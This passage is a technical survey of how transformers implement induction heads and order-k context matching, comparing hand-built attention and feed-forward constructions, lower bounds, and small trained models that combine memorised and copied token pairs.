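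The matrix $W^*$ defines the similarity score. If token vectors are one-hot and $W^* = bI$, a position scores $b$ when the token before it equals the current token, and 0 otherwise. The paper's Theorem 3.1 shows that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, width $2d$ and no feed-forward layers can approximate this function with an error of at most $Ce^{-p}$ at every sequence length, where $p$ is a parameter of the first layer and $C$ does not depend on the length.

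The proof starts with $x_s$ in the first half of the stream and zeros in the second half. The first head's queries and keys are zero, so its attention depends only on a distance penalty. The score from position $i$ to position $j$ is $-p(i-j-1)$, which is 0 for the previous token, $-p$ for the one before it, and so on. The weights therefore form a geometric series, and the tokens before the previous one receive at most $e^{-p}$ of the total weight, however many there are. The head writes the weighted average, which is almost exactly $x_{s-1}$, into the second half.

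The second head takes its query from the first half of the stream at position $L$, its keys from the second half at each position, and its values from the first half. Its scores are those of the target function with a slightly blurred $x_{s-1}$, and the blur leads to an error of at most

$$2\,\|W^*\|_{1,1}\; e^{-p}$$

where $\|W^*\|_{1,1}$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. With three one-hot tokens and $b = 4$ the sum is 12, so $p = 10$ keeps the error to about 0.001 at any length. In Bietti and colleagues' first memory, by contrast, every wrong position has the same score of zero, and their total weight grows as positions accumulate.

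The proof departs from a standard transformer in two ways. First, it omits the residual connection around layer 2, but this is harmless, because a third block of $d$ coordinates could hold the output instead. Second, no position may attend to itself. This matters more: with the usual causal mask, a penalty that grows with distance would favour the current token over the previous one. A recipe from Yang and colleagues solves this by including $j$ and $j^2$ in the position vectors. The score

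$$2(i-1)j - j^2 = (i-1)^2 - \big(j-(i-1)\big)^2$$

is highest at $j = i-1$. From position 6, for instance, positions 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. Multiplying these scores by a constant makes the preference as strong as desired, and the weight on all other positions again stays bounded at any length. The price is that the position vectors contain numbers as large as the square of the length.

### The example in numbers

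In A B A C A B A, let the layer-2 score be $b$ at the matching positions 2, 4 and 6 and 0 at the other four. The induction head's average then has these shares:

$$A: \frac{4}{4 + 3e^b}, \qquad B: \frac{2e^b}{4 + 3e^b}, \qquad C: \frac{e^b}{4 + 3e^b}$$

| $b$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
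| 8 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

At $b = 0$ the head attends equally to all seven positions, and its output is the token frequencies 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. As $b$ grows, the output tends to the in-context count estimate, which is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. Changing $b$ alone therefore moves the circuit from one-point to two-point statistics.

Wang and colleagues' formula gives slightly different values because it leaves out the first and last positions. At $b = 0$ its shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but the limit is the same. Leaving out the last position matters when a text ends in A A, because the formula then omits the most recent pair.

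How large $b$ must be depends on how rare the matches are. If $m$ of $n$ positions match, the others receive a share of

$$\frac{n-m}{n-m+m e^b}$$

In a typical Markov chain with a fixed table, the fraction of matching positions stabilises as the sequence grows, so the same $b$ works at any length. Ordinary text can require a much larger $b$. With a single match among 1,000 tokens, $b = 4$ gives the match only 5 per cent of the weight, and reaching 98 per cent takes a $b$ of about 10.8. Wang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the transformer reproduces the softmax average for a given $W^*$, but that average may be far from the count, so a large enough $b$ is still needed. A sharper $W^*$ brings the average closer to the count but also raises the constant in the error bound, which a larger $p$ can offset.

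If there is no match, every score is zero and the head returns the token frequencies. Elhage and colleagues found that trained induction heads instead attend to the start token and do nothing. The hand-built circuit can also copy only when there is a match, using attention alone, if the start token has a value of zero and a fixed score of $b/2$. With $b = 20$ and 1,000 other tokens, the start token receives 96 per cent of the weight when nothing matches and almost none when something does.

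### Averaging the matches or choosing the latest

As $b$ grows, softmax attention approaches what Yang and colleagues call average-hard attention, which divides the weight equally among all positions with the highest score. To attend only to the latest match, the head needs rightmost-hard attention, which puts all the weight on the last of those positions.

Wang and colleagues prefer averaging as a description of induction heads. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the token D is followed several times by the rest of "Dursley", and Elhage and colleagues' induction head detects all of these occurrences, not only the most recent. Which rule predicts better depends on the data. Averaging uses all the evidence about a fixed Markov chain, while using only the latest match adapts faster if A's usual successor changes partway through.

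Yang and colleagues select the latest match with the same two layers by adding a tie-breaker to the scores, such as $j/n$ for position $j$ in a sequence of length $n$. The tie-breaker must be small enough that no other position outscores a match. In A B A B A C A, if a match adds 1 to the score, the successors at positions 2, 4 and 6 score 1.29, 1.57 and 1.86, and no other position scores more than 1. Multiplying every score by 20 gives the C at position 6 about 99.7 per cent of the attention weight.

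Selecting the latest match requires much larger scores than averaging does. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, the tie-breaker differs by only 0.001 between neighbouring positions, so separating the scores of two adjacent matches by 5 requires a multiplier of 5,000. The multiplier grows roughly in proportion to the sequence length, whereas averaging needs at most logarithmic growth. A number of size $n$ takes only about $\log n$ bits, which is within the precision that Sanford and colleagues allow their two-layer model.

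Some of Yang and colleagues' related recipes do use feed-forward layers. One finds the previous token when the position vectors show only whether a position is odd or even. It uses one head for each case and a feed-forward layer to select the right result, but the quadratic score makes this unnecessary. Another recipe outputs the token that has most often followed the current one. Attention counts every pair of tokens, and a feed-forward layer compares the counts. In their example, A C A B D A C D C A, C has followed A twice and B has followed it once. An averaging induction head already gives C two thirds and B one third, so picking the highest logit yields the same answer without the comparison. Exact matching on one token therefore needs no feed-forward layer, whether the circuit averages the matches or takes the latest, if the position vectors are rich enough and the scores can be large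 enough.

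## Constructions in which feed-forward layers help with matching

The two-head circuit compares one token with one token. Order-$k$ matching requires more. Position $j$ matches the end of the text, position $n$, only if the $k$ tokens before $j$ are the same as the last $k$ tokens of the text, in the same order:

$$t_{j-r} = t_{n+1-r}, \qquad r = 1, \dots, k$$

Position $j$ therefore needs a record of the $k$ tokens before it, and position $n$ needs a record of its own last $k$ tokens. A transformer can collect these records with more heads, more layers, or some nonlinear processing between two attention layers.

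### One copying head per token

The most direct method gives the first layer $k$ heads. Head $r$ copies the token $r$ places back into its own part of the residual stream, and a single head in layer 2 adds up the agreements. D'Angelo and colleagues write the layer-2 score of position $j$ as

$$\sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\, \mathbb{1}[t_{j-r} = t_{n+1-r}]$$

If every $\beta_r$ equals $\beta$, a position with $m$ agreements gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta m}$. This construction uses only attention, but it needs more heads and a wider residual stream as $k$ grows. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of width $(k+2)V + k + 1$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens.

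In A B A C A B A with $k = 2$, the last two tokens are B A. Position 4 follows the same pair and holds C. Position 6 follows C A, which agrees only on the more recent token, and holds B. Positions 3, 5 and 7 have no agreements, and all three hold A. (Positions 1 and 2 have too few predecessors, so the position scores exclude them.) The three weights are $3$ for A, $e^{\beta}$ for B and $e^{2\beta}$ for C, which gives these shares:

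| $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The head gives the exact order-2 count only when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 2$ it still assigns some probability to B, because B has followed A in a different context.

D'Angelo and colleagues show that this resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, an older technique that takes a fixed weighted average of the estimates from contexts of every length up to $k$. Let $\gamma = e^{\beta} - 1$, so that $e^{\beta m} = (1+\gamma)^m$. Expanding the power gives one term $\gamma^{|M|}$ for every subset $M$ of the places where the contexts agree. The head's output is therefore a mixture of count estimates, one for each subset of the $k$ places. If no earlier position matches all $k$ tokens, the full-length estimate drops out without a separate rule, leaving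 the shorter ones. Unlike the older technique, the head also gives weight to contexts that agree on an older token but not on the latest one.

The right amount of smoothing depends on the length of the text. With a vocabulary of five tokens and $k = 2$, an approximation by D'Angelo and colleagues puts the best $\beta$ at about 2.0 for a text of 64 tokens and 4.4 for one of 1,000. A start token can provide another kind of smoothing. If its value is an equal mixture of all tokens in the vocabulary and its score is $k\beta + \log(\alpha V)$, it has the weight of $\alpha V$ exact matches, and for large $\beta$ the head adds $\alpha$ to every count. With $\alpha = 1$, the example gives probabilities of 1/2 for C and 1/4 each for A and B.

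D'Angelo and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers of width 64, with layer normalisation and feed-forward layers, on order-2 chains over five tokens. In one task, contexts that ended in the same token tended to have similar successors, so partial matches were informative. The trained model copied tokens from one and two places back, then spread its attention over full and partial matches. A hand-built attention-only model with two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, predicted about as well. The feed-forward layers therefore seem to have added little when there were enough heads to copy the whole context. Training made $\beta_1$ larger than $\beta_2$, so agreement on the latest token counted for more.

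Copying from exactly $r$ places back requires a separate position score for each distance. Wang and colleagues allow only a penalty that grows steadily with distance, so every head prefers the nearest token. Their first layer gets around this by combining heads. For instance, a head with a very steep penalty returns $x_{i-1}$, while a gentler one returns approximately

$$(1-\rho)\,(x_{i-1} + \rho\, x_{i-2} + \rho^2 x_{i-3} + \dots)$$

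for some $\rho$ below 1. Subtracting $(1-\rho)$ times the first output and dividing by $\rho(1-\rho)$ leaves $x_{i-2}$ plus a remainder of order $\rho$. These operations are linear, so the heads' output matrices can perform them. For context length $k$ and $H$ heads, Wang and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 bounds the error by $(C/H)^q$ at every sequence length, where $q$ can be any positive integer and $C$ grows in proportion to $(k+1)q^2$. The number of heads still has to grow with $k$.

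### More layers instead of more heads

One head per layer is enough if the number of layers can grow. In a construction by Rajaraman and colleagues, the layer-1 head divides its attention equally between positions $i$ and $i-1$, so each position then stores information about two tokens. The layer-2 head does the same with positions $i$ and $i-2$, which brings the number to four, and each further layer doubles it. Because each position also keeps its earlier record, a linear map can separate the tokens.

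Matching needs a position's own token and the $k$ before it, so this method takes $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ layers to collect the tokens and one more to compare them. Rajaraman and colleagues' theorem gives $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ as the total, which appears to be one too few, since a single layer could then do one-token matching. For order 7, the corrected count is four layers with one head each, compared with two layers and seven copying heads for the direct method. The stream still has to keep every token separately, so its width grows with $k$.

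### Packing the context into one vector

Rajaraman and colleagues avoid the growing width by storing the whole context in one vector with $V$ coordinates. Let $e(t)$ be the vector with a 1 in the coordinate of token $t$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $s_k = (3^k - 1)/2$. The code of the last $k$ tokens at position $i$ is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{s_k} \sum_{r=0}^{k-1} 3^r\, e(t_{i-r})$$

and the code of the $k$ tokens before position $i$ is $v_i = u_{i-1}$. A single head can compute either code, because the weights are positive and sum to one. A score of $r \log 3$ for the token $r$ places back, with far lower scores outside the window, produces them. After multiplication by $s_k$, the base-3 digits of each coordinate show where that token occurs, so different contexts always have different codes. The total width is $6V + 3$, whatever $k$ is.

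The construction has three layers with one head each. Layer 1 computes $u$, layer 2 computes $v$, and layer 3 compares $u_n$ with $v_j$ at every position $j$.

An ordinary dot product is not good enough for this comparison. Suppose the text ends in a c, so that with $k = 2$ its code is $u = 0.75a + 0.25c$, writing $a$ for $e(a)$ and so on. These are its similarities to the codes of some earlier contexts:

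| Tokens before $j$ | Code $v_j$ | Dot product with $u$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a c | $0.75a + 0.25c$ | 0.625 | 1.000 |
| a a | $a$ | 0.750 | 0.949 |
| a b | $0.75a + 0.25b$ | 0.563 | 0.900 |
| c a | $0.75c + 0.25a$ | 0.375 | 0.600 |
| c c | $c$ | 0.250 | 0.316 |
| b c | $0.75b + 0.25c$ | 0.063 | 0.100 |

By dot product, the wrong context a a beats the correct one. Its code is longer, because both tokens fall in the same coordinate. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the two vectors and puts the correct context first. This always works, since for vectors of length one

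$$\hat u \cdot \hat v = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat u - \hat v\|^2$$

which reaches its maximum only when the two are equal.

A different query would not solve the problem. If a query gives each token $x$ a score $q(x)$, the context $a\,c$ scores $0.75\,q(a) + 0.25\,q(c)$, which is a weighted average of the scores of $a\,a$ and $c\,c$. A weighted average cannot exceed both of its inputs, so at least one of the two wrong contexts scores at least as high as the right one.

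Layer normalisation supplies the missing division, since it subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the model stores $-x$ next to $x$, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is proportional to the length of $x$, so the result is $x$ scaled to a fixed length. Normalisation is the nonlinear step that matters in this construction. The feed-forward layers only pass the codes on to be normalised, and ReLU leaves the codes unchanged because they have no negative entries.

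Normalisation creates false matches at the start of the text. If the text begins with $a$, position 2 has only one predecessor, and its code is the same as that of a position preceded by $a\,a$. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore add a signal that shows whether a position has $k$ predecessors, and the last layer gives a lower score to positions that don't.

### A lower bound without the nonlinear parts

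Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a limit for transformers that have neither feed-forward layers nor layer normalisation. They assume that in every layer before the last, the attention weights depend only on positions and not on the tokens found there. If a model has $L$ layers and $H_\ell$ heads in layer $\ell$, its last layer cannot produce an order-$k$ matching pattern when

$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (H_\ell + 1) \le k - 2$$

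With one head per layer, two layers fail from order 4 and three layers from order 6. A two-layer model needs at least $k-2$ heads in its first layer, so the direct method's $k$ heads are close to the minimum. (For two layers with one head each, the averaging argument suggests that even order 2 is out of reach, so the bound is probably not tight for the smallest models.)

The proof uses sequences with two possible tokens. When attention weights are fixed, all layers before the last compute linear functions of the tokens. Each head contributes a weighted sum of what earlier layers stored, and a layer with $H$ heads multiplies the number of independent sums by at most $H+1$. The product in the theorem therefore limits how many independent combinations of tokens the last layer can compare. With $k-2$ or fewer such combinations, no choice of weights can give each of the $2^k$ contexts its highest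 score at an exact match.

Evidence for the fixed-attention assumption is mixed. In a trained order-1 model, Rajaraman and colleagues found that the first layer's attention hardly varied across 100 sequences. In models for orders 2 and 3, the attention of some heads did vary with the text, which they attribute to unfinished training. The evidence is therefore weaker at higher orders, where the theorem is most interesting. The theorem also rules out only one mechanism, since a model might estimate the probabilities without forming a matching pattern.

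Rajaraman and colleagues trained complete transformers with one head per layer on binary sequences. Two-layer models learned chains up to order 4, and three-layer models learned chains of order 8, the highest order tested. Edelman and colleagues had earlier reported that single-head models did no better than one-token matching, and longer training probably accounts for part of the difference. The two-layer and three-layer results both exceed the bound for models without nonlinear parts. This suggests that feed-forward layers or normalisation helped with the matching, though the bound also does not apply when attention weights depend on the tokens.

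Nonlinear parts do much less for a model with a single attention layer. Even with feed-forward layers and normalisation, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that one layer can compute the order-3 count estimate to within $1/(3n)$ only if

$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge \frac{n}{3}$$

where $p$ is the precision in bits, $H$ the number of heads, $d$ the width and $n$ the sequence length. The proof again divides the sequence between Alice and Bob, but this time both send messages. Alice can then combine the outputs of her heads before she sends them, so the number of heads and the width add up instead of multiplying.

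### A feed-forward block in place of an attention layer

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces the three layers to two. One option is to keep the codes and put two heads in the first layer, one for $u$ and one for $v$. The paper's main construction uses one head per layer. The first head computes only $v$, and a feed-forward block between the two attention layers computes $u$ from $v$.

Suppose $k = 2$ and the text ends in b, a, c. At the position of c, the first head looks one and two places back and gives them weights of 1/4 and 3/4:

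$$v = 0.25a + 0.75b$$

The code needed for the query is $0.75a + 0.25c$. The token $c$ is already in the stream as the position's own token, and multiplying $v$ by 3 gives $a$ the right weight. But this also produces an unwanted $2.25b$, and a linear map cannot distinguish the older token in $v$ from the newer one.

A threshold can isolate the oldest token, because that token has more weight than all the others together. The feed-forward block subtracts 0.25 from every coordinate of $v$ and applies ReLU. The a coordinate becomes 0 and the b coordinate becomes 0.5. Subtraction takes the c coordinate to $-0.25$, and ReLU raises it to 0. The result is $0.5b$, which normalisation turns into $b$. If the text had ended in b, b, c instead, $v$ would have been $b$ and the threshold would have left $0.75b$, which also normalises to $b$, so the output is one-hot in both cases.

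With $b$ isolated, the rest is linear:

$$u = 3v + \frac{c - 9b}{4} = 0.75a + 2.25b + 0.25c - 2.25b = 0.75a + 0.25c$$

For general $k$, start from $s_k v_n = \sum_{r=1}^{k} 3^{r-1} e(t_{n-r})$. Multiplying by 3 moves every token up one place in the code, adding $e(t_n)$ fills the lowest place, and subtracting $3^k e(t_{n-k})$ removes the token that has dropped out of the window. Dividing by $s_k$ gives

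$$u_n = 3v_n + \frac{e(t_n) - 3^k e(t_{n-k})}{s_k}$$

The oldest token has weight $3^{k-1}/s_k$ in $v_n$. The other weights sum to $(3^{k-1}-1)/(2s_k)$, which is less than half the oldest token's weight, and the block uses this sum as its threshold.

An earlier position that follows a c has $v_j = 0.75a + 0.25c$, the same code as $u_n$. Once both are normalised, the layer-2 head finds that position by cosine similarity and copies its token.

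The "two layers" in the paper's title are attention layers. Between them, the construction has three feed-forward layers in a row, each with its own normalisation, or two if the second attention layer normalises its queries and keys. An ordinary transformer has only one there, but that could be enough to compute $u$. For $k = 2$, a coordinate $x$ of $v$ can only be 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and the function

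$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.25) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.75)$$

is 0 for the first two values and 1 for the others. It isolates b without any normalisation.

The constructions compare as follows, with the corrected number of layers for the doubling method:

| Method | Attention layers | Heads in layer 1 | Width | Nonlinear steps besides softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | 2 | $k$ | $(k+2)V + k + 1$ | none |
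| Doubling | $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$ | 1 | up to about $2kV$ | none |
| Codes, three layers | 3 | 1 | $6V + 3$ | normalisation |
| Codes, two heads | 2 | 2 | $6V + 3$ | normalisation |
| Codes, feed-forward block | 2 | 1 | $6V + 3$ | ReLU and normalisation |

### ReLU or normalisation can be enough

*What One Cannot, Two Can* concludes that ReLU and layer normalisation are both critical to this kind of matching. Its construction needs both, but small changes make either one unnecessary.

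The ReLU step is needed because the first head gives most weight to the oldest token, which the query then has to discard. Suppose the head gives most weight to the latest token instead. At the end of b, a, c it then computes $v = 0.75a + 0.25b$, and a linear map can form the query

$$0.75c + \tfrac{1}{3}v = 0.75c + 0.25a + 0.083b$$

The code of a c with the new weights is $0.75c + 0.25a$, so the query is nearly right even with b left in. If the keys have length one, the correct context scores 0.791 and the closest wrong one, c c, scores 0.750. The correct context also scores highest when some of the three tokens are the same. For longer contexts, the leftover token has even less weight, and the method still works if the weights fall off steeply enough. Two single-head layers with normalised keys can therefore do order-$k$ matching without ReLU.

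ReLU can also replace the normalisation. A feed-forward layer can compute the squared length of $v_j$ and store it as an extra number at position $j$. The next head can then use the score

$$2\,u \cdot v_j - \|v_j\|^2 = \|u\|^2 - \|u - v_j\|^2$$

which is highest when the codes are equal. With the original weights, the correct context a c scores $1.25 - 0.625 = 0.625$, and a a scores $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. Since each coordinate has only a few possible values, a handful of ReLU units per token can compute the squares exactly.

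If a single head with fixed weights collects the context, a nonlinear step must follow before a second head can do the matching. Either a feed-forward layer or normalisation can provide that step.

### The price in precision

The codes save width by storing differences between contexts as small differences in size. For order 2, the cosine similarities of the correct context and its closest competitor differ by 0.051. To give the correct context 100 times as much attention as the competitor, the head must multiply the similarities by about 90. This multiplier rises to about 1,300 for order 3, 14,000 for order 4 and 100 million for order 8. With separate copying heads, a score of $\beta = 4.6$ per matching token is enough at any order.

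Both papers state that, in theory, the number of bits per parameter need only be proportional to $k + \log n$ for an error of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the sequence length. In practice, the smallest gap in similarity at order 8 is about $5 \times 10^{-8}$, slightly less than the spacing of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ between ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. The three-layer model that Rajaraman and colleagues trained for order 8 is therefore unlikely to use exactly this code, although it could use a similar one with less steep weights.

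The codes also treat partial matches differently than the copying heads do. In the table of similarities, a b shares only the older token with a c and scores 0.900, while b c shares only the latest token with a c and scores 0.100. D'Angelo and colleagues' models learned the opposite preference when partial matches were informative. This makes no difference with a very large multiplier, as long as an exact match exists, but with a moderate one the head would give most of its remaining attention to contexts that share only the older token with the current one.

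### What the trained attention maps show

*What One Cannot, Two Can* also reports attention maps from trained models with two layers and one head per layer, on binary chains of orders 1 to 3. In the order-3 model, the first head's average attention rises from one to three places back and is close to zero beyond that. The second head's attention resembles the ideal pattern for order-3 matching.

The first map is evidence for the construction because its weights increase towards the oldest token, as the threshold method requires, whereas the version without ReLU requires them to decrease. The largest weight in the query's record is therefore on the token that no longer belongs to the context, and something has to compensate for it.

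The maps do not show that the feed-forward layer does this in the way the construction describes, because they show only which positions the heads attend to, not what happens to the result in between. With binary tokens there are only eight contexts of length three, so the feed-forward layer could have learned a separate response to each one. Rising weights also need not have the ratios 1 : 3 : 9. The first map is an average over many sequences, so it could hide attention that changes with the text, in which case attention itself might perform some of the nonlinear computation.

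The second map provides even less evidence about the mechanism, since any model that attends to the correct matches will produce a similar one. A stronger test would be to look for hidden units that respond to the token three places back regardless of the other two, then check whether removing them disrupts the matching as the formula for $u$ predicts. The paper proves convergence only for order 1, and the proof assumes that the feed-forward block's output is correct.

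### Similarity beyond exact matches

So far, the comparison has been between identical tokens. Wang and colleagues consider a more general induction head that can use any similarity function $g$ between the current context and an earlier one. If $X_n$ is the current context and $Y_j$ the $k$ tokens before position $j$, the head computes

$$\sum_j a_j x_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp g(X_n, Y_j)}{\sum_l \exp g(X_n, Y_l)}$$

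Ordinary attention can match single tokens in many ways. If the vocabulary fits into the width of the head, the head's matrices can store a separate score for every pair of tokens, so it can match a word with its synonym or opposite as easily as with itself. Longer contexts are harder to match, because when separate copying heads have stored the tokens of a context, the next head's score for that context is a sum of one contribution from each token. Suppose a query should match "hot dog" but not "hot day", "big dog" or "big day". The scores of "hot dog" and "big day" must add up to the same total as those of "hot day" and "big dog", because both pairs contain the same words in the same places, so "hot dog" can't be the only phrase with a high score. A feed-forward layer can respond to the combination of "hot" and "dog" and store that response as a new feature for attention to compare.

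Wang and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 generalises this idea. They expand the similarity function into a sum of products,

$$g(X, Y) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \sigma_i\, \phi_i(X)\, \psi_i(Y)$$

much as a singular value decomposition does for a matrix. The first layer's heads collect the tokens, and its feed-forward layer approximates the functions $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ for the leading terms. The dot product in layer 2 multiplies each pair and adds the results, which approximately reproduces $g$. Here the feed-forward layer determines what counts as similar, while attention still does the comparing and copying.

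For $H$ heads, feed-forward layers of width $M$ and sequences of length $L$, the error is at most $E_1 + E_2$, with

$$E_1 = A\left(\frac{C}{H}\right)^{q}, \qquad E_2 = B\, L^{1/(1+2\alpha)}\, M^{-\alpha/(1+3\alpha)}$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ depend on $g$, and $\alpha$ describes how well-behaved $g$ is. The first term comes from collecting the tokens and the second from approximating the similarity function. With $\alpha = 1$, halving the second term requires 16 times the width, and keeping it constant when the text length doubles requires about 2.5 times the width. Even for the best-behaved functions, halving the second term requires about eight times the width.

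These are upper bounds, so a trained model may need far less. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for dot-product matching, which holds for every input and every length with the same number of heads. Theorem 3.4 bounds a root-mean-square error over inputs, and the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. The theorem shows that feed-forward layers are sufficient for general similarity functions, but not that any particular function requires them.

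## Trained two-layer models: copied pairs and memorised pairs

The constructions so far only copy from earlier in the current text. A model trained on text also has to use pairs it has memorised, such as "t" and the "h" that often follows it, when the current text doesn't yet contain an example. Bietti and colleagues designed a task that needs both kinds of prediction and trained small transformers on it.

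The vocabulary has 65 characters, and most of each 256-character sequence follows the pair statistics of a small collection of Shakespeare's text. These global pairs are the same in every sequence. A few trigger characters instead each get a randomly chosen successor that stays fixed within a sequence. If "a" and "t" are the triggers, "b" might always follow "a" and "s" always follow "t" in one sequence, with different successors in the next. The model can memorise the global pairs, but it has to copy the triggers' successors from the context.

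The task uses either fixed triggers, which are the same characters in every sequence, or random triggers, which change from one sequence to the next. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer and ordinary feed-forward layers predicted the triggers' successors with over 99 per cent accuracy for fixed triggers and 95 per cent for random ones. These figures exclude each trigger's first occurrence, when its successor could not be known. A one-layer model reached about 55 per cent. This is still far above chance, probably because the successor of a common trigger is also unusually common in the sequence, and a single layer can count characters.

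### What the simplified model stores where

To see which weights do what, Bietti and colleagues trained a simplified version with only four trainable matrices. Three of them are the attention memories of the hand-built circuit, $W_K^{(1)}$, $W_K^{(2)}$ and $W_O^{(2)}$. The fourth is a linear feed-forward matrix $W_F$ after the second attention layer. Everything else stays fixed, including the embeddings and the other value and output matrices. In this model, $W_F$ could hold the global pairs in the form

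$$W_F = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} \log \pi(b \mid a)\; u_b\, E(a)^\top$$

where $\pi(b \mid a)$ is the probability that $b$ comes after $a$ in the Shakespeare text and $u_b$ is the readout vector for $b$. Given the embedding of $a$, this matrix produces the correct logits.

Because the embeddings never change, a probe can test each matrix separately by giving it a known vector. For an attention memory that should turn $u_i$ into $v_i$, a pair passes if $W u_i$ overlaps more with $v_i$ than with any other candidate, and the score is the fraction of pairs that pass. For $W_F$, the probe feeds in each character's embedding, applies the readout and softmax, and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi$, which is zero when the two distributions agree.

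This divergence fell quickly early in training, well before the model copied reliably, so $W_F$ learns the global pairs. In a separate experiment, Bietti and colleagues removed $W_F$ and trained only on the triggers' successors. The attention matrices alone reached near-perfect accuracy.

These results are consistent with attention copying characters and the feed-forward layer storing the global pairs, but the design favours that outcome. For copying, $W_O^{(2)}$ has to map each attended character to itself at the output, so it cannot easily map that character to its usual successor as well. The other attention matrices that write to the residual stream cannot learn anything, which leaves $W_F$ as the only convenient place to store the global pairs.

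Wang and Sato trained on sequences of 256 tokens. The probes also showed that, with a separate vector for each position, the first head failed to learn most of the previous-token links beyond position 128. If a trigger first appears that late, the model can fail to copy the token that followed it. With position vectors that mark relative distance, the head stored over 90 per cent of the links it needed.

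### When recall and copying disagree

Both layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so their logits add too. For a circuit with sharply peaked attention, Wang and Sato derive a logit for token $b$ after token $a$ of roughly

$$\ell_b \approx \log \pi(b \mid a) + \tau\, \hat{P}(b \mid a)$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the in-context count estimate and $\tau$ is the strength of the copying head's output. After the softmax, this becomes

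$$P(b) \propto \pi(b \mid a)\; e^{\tau \hat{P}(b \mid a)}$$

so copying multiplies the memorised probability.

Suppose the memorised probabilities after "t" are 0.5 for "h" and 0.001 for "q", but "q" has followed every earlier "t" in this sequence. The copied "q" overtakes "h" only if $e^\tau > 500$, or $\tau > 6.2$. With $\tau = 1$, copying improves the odds of "q" by a factor of only 2.7. If a pair never occurs in the training data, its memorised probability is zero, and no amount of copying could overcome a logarithm of minus infinity. Wang and Sato therefore set a small minimum probability. With a minimum of one in a million, $\tau$ has to exceed about 13 for such a pair to overtake "h".

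They conclude that memorised knowledge in this model can suppress tokens but not promote them, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. This distinction doesn't affect the prediction. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the softmax output unchanged, so lowering the logits of every alternative to "h" has the same effect as raising the logit of "h".

A more serious limitation is that the formula uses the share of matches and ignores their number. One earlier match out of one gives the same boost as twenty out of twenty, although twenty are much better evidence.

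Wang and Sato tested the formula on a transformer trained with pairs of capitals and countries. Their prompts paired a capital several times with one wrong partner, then several times with another, and ended with the capital alone. The partner that had appeared more often usually won. Memorised answers were more common when the two counts were equal, as the formula predicts, since each partner then gets a boost of only $\tau/2$. They were also more common when nearly all the matches agreed, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts.

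What would a good combination look like? With fixed triggers the problem disappears, because $W_F$ can simply leave out the trigger characters and let attention handle them. With random triggers, the model has to infer from the sequence whether the current character is a trigger. Suppose that one character in ten is a trigger and that all 65 successors are equally likely. If $b$ has come after $a$ on all $n$ earlier occasions, Bayes' rule gives

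$$P(a \text{ is a trigger}) = \frac{0.1/65}{0.1/65 + 0.9\,\pi(b \mid a)^n}$$

For an ordinary pair with $\pi(b \mid a) = 0.3$, the posterior probability of copying is below 1 per cent after one occurrence and 41 per cent after five. For a rare pair with $\pi(b \mid a) = 0.001$, it is 63 per cent after one occurrence and 99.9 per cent after two. A single occurrence is therefore strong evidence for copying only when the pair is rare.

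Bietti and colleagues report that the trained models often predicted the character that the induction head copied, but tended to make the global prediction instead when that character was already among the most likely successors.

This decision depends on the current character and the copied one together. The feed-forward layer receives both because it comes after the second attention layer. A linear $W_F$ cannot respond to the combination, but a nonlinear layer could. Late in training, the probe scores of $W_O^{(2)}$ and $W_F$ became slightly worse, and Bietti and colleagues suspect that $W_F$ had begun to use the head's output to distinguish triggers from ordinary characters. If so, even this very small model does not fully separate memory from copying.

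### Removing feed-forward layers

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a less restricted model on a related task. The model can learn all the matrices in both attention layers, and a ReLU feed-forward layer follows each one. Every sequence has the same single trigger. The token after the trigger is equally likely to be a target character, which changes from sequence to sequence, or a generic token, which is always the same. The generic token represents words like "the", which is a reasonable guess after "to" in almost any text, even when a name from earlier in the sentence is the better answer.

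The full model correctly gave the generic token a probability of about one half. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the probability of the target rose to about 0.98. The attention maps show that the second head attended to the places where the target followed the trigger and avoided those where the generic token did. Attention therefore supplied only the target, and the second feed-forward layer supplied the generic token.

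The task did not force this split. An averaging induction head that attended to both kinds of place would have copied the generic token about half the time with no help from the feed-forward layer. But the true probability is exactly one half in every sequence, and a count from a few occurrences can be far off, so a memorised value predicts better. (The generic token also gives the feed-forward weights a much stronger training signal than the attention weights at the start.)

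It is less clear that the second feed-forward layer stored a pair. Chen and colleagues trained the model only on the final prediction, where the current token is always the trigger, so the layer never had to distinguish the trigger from other tokens. In the trained model, it raised the generic token's score for every input token, which is simpler than storing a table of pairs. Their comparison of models with the same total number of parameters is better evidence about real pairs. After 100 training steps on the Shakespeare pair statistics, models with a smaller share of feed-forward parameters had a higher loss.

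The effect of removing a layer also depends on the architecture:

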